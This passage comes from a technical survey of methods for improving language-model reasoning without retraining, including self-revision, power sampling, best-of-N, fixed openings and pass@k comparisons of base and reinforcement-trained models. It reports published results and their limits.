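The rates vary from model to model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and changed only 4.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 92%. The model started at 79.5% and gained 6.5 points. The more accurate a model already is, the higher its recovery rate must be relative to its harm rate for revision to help. At 95% accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate.

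A model that can partly tell which of its answers are wrong can still lose accuracy when asked to reconsider them. In *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), a simulated user questioned the answers of ten models on seven tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were correct, so these changes would have lost it about 9 points and gained it at most about 3.5. The measured loss was 6.4 points. The challenge itself also pressures a model to change its answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

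Zhang also found that the wording of the instruction to revise matters when nothing suggests that anyone disagrees with the model's answer. On BoolQ, 11 models revised the same first answers under five instructions, all of which lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and stronger encouragement to switch added more errors than corrections.

Some of Zhang's largest gains probably reflect weak first answers. Qwen2.5-7B began at 21.7% on GSM8K, but in Mirzaei's tests the same model scored 88.7% in one attempt when it wrote out its reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B also started low, at 17.4%, so its gain does not show that revision would improve a properly prompted answer. On Corr2Cause, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%. Three other models began at exactly 84.77% on that test, which is probably the score for answering "no" every time, so Qwen3-Coder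 may have gained by answering "no" more often rather than by reasoning better.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

A model that can reliably recognise a correct answer should rarely change one, so its harm rate can approach zero. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* using Boolean satisfiability problems. Each problem gives the model a logical formula made up of clauses, and the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause has at least one true part.

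A model that sets all three variables to true in the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) satisfies the first two clauses but not the last. Checking this takes one pass through the clauses. The failed clause also shows where the error is, because B or C has to change, and setting B to false solves the problem. Finding a solution from scratch can be far harder, since 30 variables allow over a billion combinations, but checking one combination is still easy.

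Stav and colleagues asked five models to solve 234 such problems and then to verify and revise their answers. They also tested the models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. Each cell shows accuracy before and after revision.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open-ended | HLE |
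|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3; 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and no model did so for more than 2.1% of all its answers. This is how Gemini 3 Pro could still improve from a starting point of 97%, where even a modest rate of such errors would have cancelled the benefit. On the other two benchmarks, the rate reached 13.25% for some models, and Gemini 3 Pro gained less than two points on each. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons towards its first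 answer.

They also asked two language models to rate how easy each of BBEH's 23 tasks was to check and how much reasoning it needed. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings (0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning). Revision raised the score on logic puzzles by 16.2 points but lowered it by 4.3 on film recommendations, which had low ratings on both measures. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell.

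The study does not compare revision with independent attempts that use the same amount of computation, so it does not show that revision is the best use of the extra computation. A simple vote would not suit satisfiability, where one formula can have many valid solutions, but a model could write several solutions and check each one. With the open-ended BBEH prompt, the model first had to give only a short answer, and in later steps it had to write a critique and then a new solution. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the model room to reason.

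There is often no easy way to check the answer to a maths word problem. In one problem that Huang and colleagues used, the host of a party needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them will not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing guests and then multiplied by 0.75, so it allowed for them twice and got nine bags instead of 12. Its arithmetic was correct, so to notice the error it had to interpret the problem again. It could easily have repeated the misreading, but in this case it found the mistake on review.

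### Finding an error and fixing it

A model can fail to correct itself because it cannot find the error or because it cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step.

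People see such errors easily. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked. But GPT-4, the best of five language models, found exactly where the first error was, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

Checking every step separately also makes false alarms more likely. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of flawless 12-step solutions. In practice, Tyen and colleagues found that accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell considerably as they moved from one question about the whole solution to detailed reasoning about every step.

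To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers gave it the location of its first error. The model tried up to eight times to produce a different version of that step, then continued from there. On the shuffled-objects task, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 20.4%, so the location accounted for much of the benefit. The location is an outside signal, although a small one, since picking out one of 12 steps takes about 3.6 bits.

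Even with this help, the model changed 6.7% of the originally correct answers (three of 45) to wrong ones. From the rates of recovery and harm on this task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that an initial accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one of 99% would fall to 92.8%.

The failures of Self-Refine also suggest that feedback is the weak step. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of maths answers and programs. The feedback misidentified where the error was in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model failed to follow it.

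Later models still had some of this weakness. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when they were given a correct one. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Training models to correct themselves

Training can change both how often a model fixes its errors and how often it makes correct answers wrong. Bilal and colleagues describe two training methods. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several attempts at the same problem, and ReVISE teaches a model to judge its answer and decide whether to stop or revise. A third method, S²R, rewards both the final answer and the steps of checking and correction. Any correct answers used in training are an outside signal, but the trained model can review its work without them. Because training changes the model's weights, its gains are weak evidence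 of what the original model could have done by itself.

Simple training can reduce unnecessary changes to a model's answers. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which a user challenged its answers. This removed 60% of the accuracy loss that such challenges caused.

Other methods train only the part that detects errors. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find wrong steps, always testing it on a kind of task left out of its training. It beat a much larger version without this training on four of the five tasks. On shuffled objects, it located 37.7% of the errors, versus 18.0% for the larger model. But it still fell short of the 60–70% at which, according to their simulations, revision would do more good than harm on most tasks. Mirzaei cites a trained checker that did better than a majority vote at about 7 billion weights, whereas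 the choice of a model of that size without such training only matched the vote.

Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help, using signs such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier decided which answers to revise. On Corr2Cause, however, the classifier was too cautious and blocked the revisions that had raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score by almost 28 points. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records are not enough to confirm that the training and test data were always separate.

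Models trained to reason can also check their work before giving a first answer, and developers can prolong this checking by inserting the word "Wait". A separate review may then help less. In Zhang's tests, all five models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family still gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points on GSM8K from revision, though some of the gain may have come from extra room to reason as well as from finding errors. The software cut off the first round of reasoning by another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 650 of 1,319 problems. On review, that model corrected 27 answers and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones.

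## Experiments with better sampling from a frozen model

Changing how the software picks each token can also improve a frozen model's answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced the clearest example, power sampling, which samples from a trained model using an algorithm whose first version dates from 1953.

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model, meaning it moves probability towards outputs that were already likely under the base model. If so, a sampler that sharpens the base model's output distribution directly should give similar gains without training, example answers or a checker.

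### Sharpening whole responses

Let p(x) be the probability that a base model gives to a complete response x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling aims to draw responses from the distribution

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible responses and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, the value that Karan and Du used, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

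Lowering the temperature to 1/α is a similar operation, but it sharpens each token separately. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model writes two-token responses with probabilities p(ab) = 0.44, p(ba) = 0.28 and p(bb) = 0.28, and never writes aa. With α = 2, the two methods weight the first token as follows.

| First token | Power sampling | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44² = 0.194, or 55% | 0.44² = 0.194, or 38% |
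| b | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, or 45% | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314, or 62% |

Power sampling squares the probability of each complete response before adding up those that share a first token, so it usually starts with a, which leads to the most likely response, ab. Low temperature adds the probabilities before squaring, so it usually starts with b, which leads to two less likely responses, and the share of ab falls from 44% to 38%. At a temperature near zero, the model always starts with b and never writes ab.

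*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to reasoning. A model asked for 2 + 2 starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. Guesses are right 55% of the time and planned answers 95%, so 71% of ordinary responses are right. With α = 4, low temperature makes guessing more common and raises accuracy only to 74%, while power sampling raises it to 86% because a planned correct answer is the most likely response.

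### Propose, compare and accept

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula for π, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. But the sum cancels when the sampler compares two responses, and the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm needs only such comparisons. Karan and Du's version works as follows:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1/α.
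2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block. This gives a proposal x′ to replace the current text x.
3. Calculate the acceptance probability, A = min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)}, where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. Switch to x′ with probability A, and otherwise keep x.

The sampler repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times before it adds the next block. The ratio of the q terms corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others.

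In the two-token example, if the sampler regenerates the whole response at the model's ordinary temperature and α = 2, the acceptance probability simplifies to min{1, p(x′)/p(x)}. The sampler always accepts a move from ba to ab, because 0.44 is greater than 0.28. It accepts the reverse move 0.28/0.44, or 64%, of the time. After many steps, it spends 55% of its time on ab, which matches the power distribution. For a response of several hundred tokens, ten steps per block are far too few to guarantee that the samples match the power distribution.

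### Results and cost

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained with GRPO reinforcement learning on problems from the MATH dataset. Each method gave one final response per question. They used a version of GPQA with 198 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
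| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
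| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning for both Qwen models. It did better than reinforcement learning on HumanEval, a programming test, but the reinforcement-learning models had been trained only on maths, and Phi had become worse at programming. Power sampling also doesn't need checkable answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges replies to general requests, it scored slightly above reinforcement learning for all three models.

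Low temperature, which requires no extra computation, provided between 63% and 77% of the gain on MATH-500. The programming gains also depend on the baseline score. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, almost twice Karan and Du's figure, and 76.2% with power sampling. That is a gain of 12 points, compared with 29 in Karan and Du's test. Different prompts, or different ways of extracting the program from the response, could explain the discrepancy.

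The original sampler uses a lot of compute because it repeatedly rewrites text. With N steps per block, blocks of B tokens and a response of T tokens, it generates about NT²/4B tokens, which is NT/4B times as many as ordinary sampling. For the average MATH-500 response of 679 tokens, with N = 10 and B = 192, the multiplier is 10 × 679/(4 × 192), or 8.84. It grows in proportion to the length of the response, so a response ten times as long would need about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that sampling this way takes roughly as much compute as the text generation in one pass of GRPO over a dataset of the same size. Power sampling needs the extra compute for every new question, while reinforcement learning needs it only during training.

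### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by calculating what low temperature leaves out. They prove that power sampling should choose the next token t with probability proportional to

p(t)^α · ζ(t),

where p(t) is the model's probability for t given the text so far, and ζ(t) is the sum of p(rest)^α over all the ways the response could continue after t. In the two-token example, a has only one continuation, so ζ(a) = 1. The two equally likely continuations of b give ζ(b) = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Multiplying the low-temperature weight of b, 0.314, by 0.5 gives 0.157, the weight under power sampling.

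For real text, the sampler estimates ζ by generating eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates. This cut the time per MATH-500 problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. When Ji and colleagues applied their sampler to a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning, it gained only 1.0 point on MATH-500, 2.5 on HumanEval and 3.1 on GPQA, possibly because the training had already done much of the sharpening.

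Azizi and colleagues generate 64 candidate responses side by side and weight each one by how well it fits the power distribution. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the software copies those and drops the rest. This took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 10 to 43 times for the original sampler. The method is faster because a graphics chip can process the candidates in parallel, though they still require about 64 times as many token predictions as one response.

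Other versions keep the propose-and-accept steps but choose better places to rewrite. If a proof's strategy is set at token 20 of 2,000, a rewrite from a random point starts early enough to change it only 1% of the time. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, rewrite from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. When they regenerated text 16 times from such points, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from points with little or no rise. In their tests, choosing these points raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 67.4% to 71.9%. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, skip any block in which the model is never very uncertain, which was 57% of blocks on HumanEval. Their method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler, with similar accuracy.

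The published MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B range only from 70.6% with the original sampler to 71.9% with Zhou and colleagues' version. The successors have so far improved speed much more than accuracy.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) built sharpening into a model's weights by training it to imitate the power distribution. Before this training, choosing among 16 candidates raised the model's MATH-500 score by 12.4 points. The training raised its score with a single response by 11.6 points, and running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more.

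### Best-of-N

A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N complete responses and keeps one. An outside checker can make the choice, but in these experiments the software keeps the response to which the model assigns the highest probability. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) compares this method with Power-SMC, the sampler of Azizi and colleagues. It also tests a version of best-of-N with pruning, which keeps the four most likely of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens and copies them to make 16 again. The scores are for MATH-500.

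| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Best of 16 | Best of 16 with pruning | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 39.0% | 63.1% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 73.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 38.9% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 46.6% |

Plain best-of-N recovered 89% of Power-SMC's gain over ordinary sampling for the Qwen base model and 64% for Phi. It recovered only about half of the gain over low-temperature sampling for each model. Pruning raised the shares of this second gain to 92% for Qwen and 80% for Phi.

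Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers work by finding likely text, without getting close to the power distribution. With α = 4, Karan and Du's sampler accepted or rejected proposals based almost entirely on which text was more likely. In one run of Power-SMC, the 64 final candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them.

To test the power distribution itself as a target, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it much more closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen model then had the best scores of any method, with 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA. But the Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so short responses tend to be more probable. The samplers that use less compute avoid this problem because they never reach the power distribution.

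Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their own sampler used, on three tests with two models. Their sampler scored higher than best-of-N at ordinary temperature in all six cases, and at low temperature in five. Ji and colleagues and Azizi and colleagues also found best-of-N clearly weaker, but they chose the response with the highest total likelihood, which favours short responses. In Talwar and colleagues' test of the Qwen base model, choosing by average likelihood per token scored 67.2%, compared with 62.6% for choosing by total likelihood.

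Majority voting is also a strong alternative in maths. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a vote among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH-500, above their sampler (75.8%) and about level with reinforcement learning (78.5%). Combining voting with sharpening may not help. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies how sharpening reduces the variety that a vote depends on, so that repeated responses can agree on the same wrong answer.

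### Fixing the first words

An even smaller intervention is to write the beginning of the response for the model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for two-token openings that improve a base model's reasoning. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write and chose the one that led to the most agreement among its sampled answers. They could make this choice without knowing the correct answers.

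For Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, the opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. The opening "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning itself raised the probability of these openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

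The opening also lengthened Olmo's responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length alone does not explain the gain. With some other openings, the responses were twice as long, yet the model scored lower than it did with no fixed opening. When Wang and colleagues cut off all responses at the same length, "Okay" still helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

The effect comes from the training text. In a late stage of Olmo's pre-training, 83% of the artificial reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues repeated a short version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. Accuracy when the model opened with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". The opening word leads the model to write in a way it has already learned but often doesn't use.

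### Interventions on 120 competition problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling and fixed openings on harder problems. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and limited each response to 8,192 tokens. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, whose pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They then changed how the original model generated text and measured how much of that gain each change recovered.

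| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% |
| Power sampling | 10.9% |
| Greedy decoding (always the most likely token) | 11.7% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| The trained model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 19.3% |

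The figures for power sampling and greedy decoding combine separate results for 2025 and for 2022–2024. The two methods differ by about one problem, so neither was clearly better. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored about three points below greedy decoding on both the 2024 and the 2025 problems. It also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Searching for likely text risks repetition because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs.

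Forcing "Alright" as the first word recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The longer opening "Alright, I" reached only 11.6%, and the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

The most successful method used the trained model to replace some of the base model's tokens. At each step, the software compared the two models' most likely next tokens. It sampled from the base model as usual if they matched and used the trained model's top token if they differed. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average response, and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Every response began with "Alright", but the later replacements added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top token wherever the models disagreed recovered much less of the gain, so most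 of the benefit came from the trained model's choices.

Borrowing choices from the trained model helps diagnose what reinforcement learning changed, but it doesn't avoid the training, because someone must first train the second model and the software must then run both models for every token. The borrowed choices also carry information from the checked answers used in that training, so they are an outside signal for the base model. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty was a good guide to where the two models differ most. Choosing the right token in those places was harder, and power sampling restricted to them scored 9.8%.

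The trained model wrote "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, so pausing to check might explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using fixed rules to insert "Wait" into the base model's responses. Inserting it whenever the model started a new section straight after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens lowered pass@1 to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Adding "Wait" after an "Alright" opening gave a pass@1 of only 0.3%.

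A pause helps if there is something to check at that point. In one successful response, the borrowed "Wait" came just after the model had added two counts, and it prompted the model to check for double counting. A fixed rule for pausing interrupts sound reasoning as readily as faulty reasoning. Among 9,099 replacements with borrowed tokens in successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were opening or pause words. The experiment does not rule out that a learned rule for when to pause could work.

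### Difficulty, length and baseline

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement about power sampling. A sampler that favours likely responses helps when those responses tend to be correct, which is more often true on MATH-500 than on AIME. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling made Qwen3-4B-Base more reliable on MATH-500, but even there it did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling did not.

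Better sampling can still help on difficult problems. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.4% on the 2026 AIME with low-temperature sampling, 9.5% with the original power sampler and 13.1% with their own. Even with their sampler, the model failed most of the problems.

Response length also matters, because power sampling matched a form of reinforcement learning that had barely lengthened the model's reasoning. In Karan and Du's comparison, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 671 tokens per MATH-500 problem, and the base model wrote 600. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote about 6,500 tokens, and its base model wrote about 3,200. Longer responses also give the sampler far more text to search with the same ten steps per block.

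The apparent gain depends most on the baseline. Karan and Du started from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 and gained 21 to 25 points on MATH-500 with the Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues started from a temperature of 0.6, with newer Qwen models and a Llama model, and gained 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added.

Differences in setup also affect the results for opening words. Wang and colleagues found that a fixed opening brought Qwen3-14B to the level of its trained version on AIME 2024 too, whereas "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base. Wang and colleagues used a larger model and allowed almost 32,000 tokens per response, nearly four times as many as in the "Alright" experiment. Their trained model had also practised on the easier MATH problems, so training may have added less beyond what the opening could provide.

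## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, the trained version should succeed more often on problems the base model can already solve but should not solve new ones. Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at the same problems and comparing their pass@k as k grows. The trained model almost always leads at k = 1, so researchers check whether it still leads after hundreds or thousands of attempts, when the base model has had more chances to produce its rarer solutions.

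### How the lead can reverse

Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 60% on problem A and lowers it from 2% to zero on problem B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| Problem A, 64 attempts | 96% | 100% |
| Problem B, 64 attempts | 73% | 0% |
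| Average pass@64 | 84% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 21 attempts, and the trained model's average can never exceed 50%. The trained model is much better for someone who needs a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check 64. Training can cause such a loss because probabilities must sum to one, so making one approach more common makes others rarer, including any that worked on problem B.

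### Where base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on maths, programming and questions about images. For maths they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained versions of these models with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, without fine-tuning them first. The base and trained versions of each model received the same prompt, without examples. Each version attempted each problem up to 128 times on most tests and up to 1,024 times on the hardest.

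The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, two stronger trained models began almost 30 points ahead of their base models, which still overtook them. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training.

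The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the 2024 AIME, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

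Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points.

| Training steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

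Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The later steps added little to pass@1 on new problems and caused most of the loss at 256 attempts. The base model's advantage with many attempts is also less general than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. Three of them also did so on the new competition problems, by at most 0.6 points.

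A base model might reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model got right in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For the 2024 AIME, the researchers first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the remaining rarely solved problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, and the trained model to four of six. A seventh problem for the base model was unclear because the solution skipped steps. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model relied on luck more than the trained model did.

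Raising the reinforcement-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap, so reduced randomness is only part of the cause. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised pass@k at every k, as one would expect from outside training data that contains whole solutions instead of only a pass or a fail.

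### Longer and more varied training

ProRL (2025) argued that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the model could explore. Its method trains for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy, and periodically replaces that copy with the current model so that learning can continue. The paper applied this method to a model with 1.5 billion weights that already had some reasoning training, and reported that it expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

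Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's eight authors, tested this claim with far more attempts in *The Invisible Leash?*. They compared each trained model with its starting model on up to 3,404 questions, with 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per maths question and 1,024 or 2,048 for the rest. The table counts questions by which model solved them at least once.

| Trained model | Weights | Solved by both | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
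|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the changes were small for the larger models. Some gains and losses must be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in thousands of attempts may miss it the next time.

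ProRL did better on some of the logic puzzles in Reasoning Gym, which ProRL's developers had used in training. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a network of 20 points, an early version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model even at the largest number of attempts. On nine others, the starting model eventually caught up. In one of these, a harder version of the colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three more kinds, the starting model overtook ProRL. When the task was counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of puzzles in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

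A model can appear to gain a new skill partly because it has learned the answer format. The starting model often wrote its answers in a form that the automatic checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, while ProRL had been trained to use the expected form. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more flexible before they compared the models, and ProRL still did better on the three kinds of puzzle. The researchers suggest that training may have helped the model combine steps it could already do separately.

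*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows what a model can solve and widens it only if continued. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order in a 300-step run that started from the same model as ProRL. On the 2025 AIME, the number of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 21 of 30 to 22, then fell to 20. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the share solved fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The run may have been too short to reach the proposed second phase.

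### Counting only correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary pass@k overrates base models. Their version uses the same estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it. When answers counted only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and another competition set, since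 the base model solved most of those problems within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. It had been trained on maths problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions with answers in other forms.

The result depends on the judge, a language model with 8 billion weights. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, tried both strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. They also required complete reasoning, so a sound solution could count as a failure if it skipped steps. This requirement may explain some of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, who read far fewer solutions but found sound reasoning in most of the base model's rare successes.

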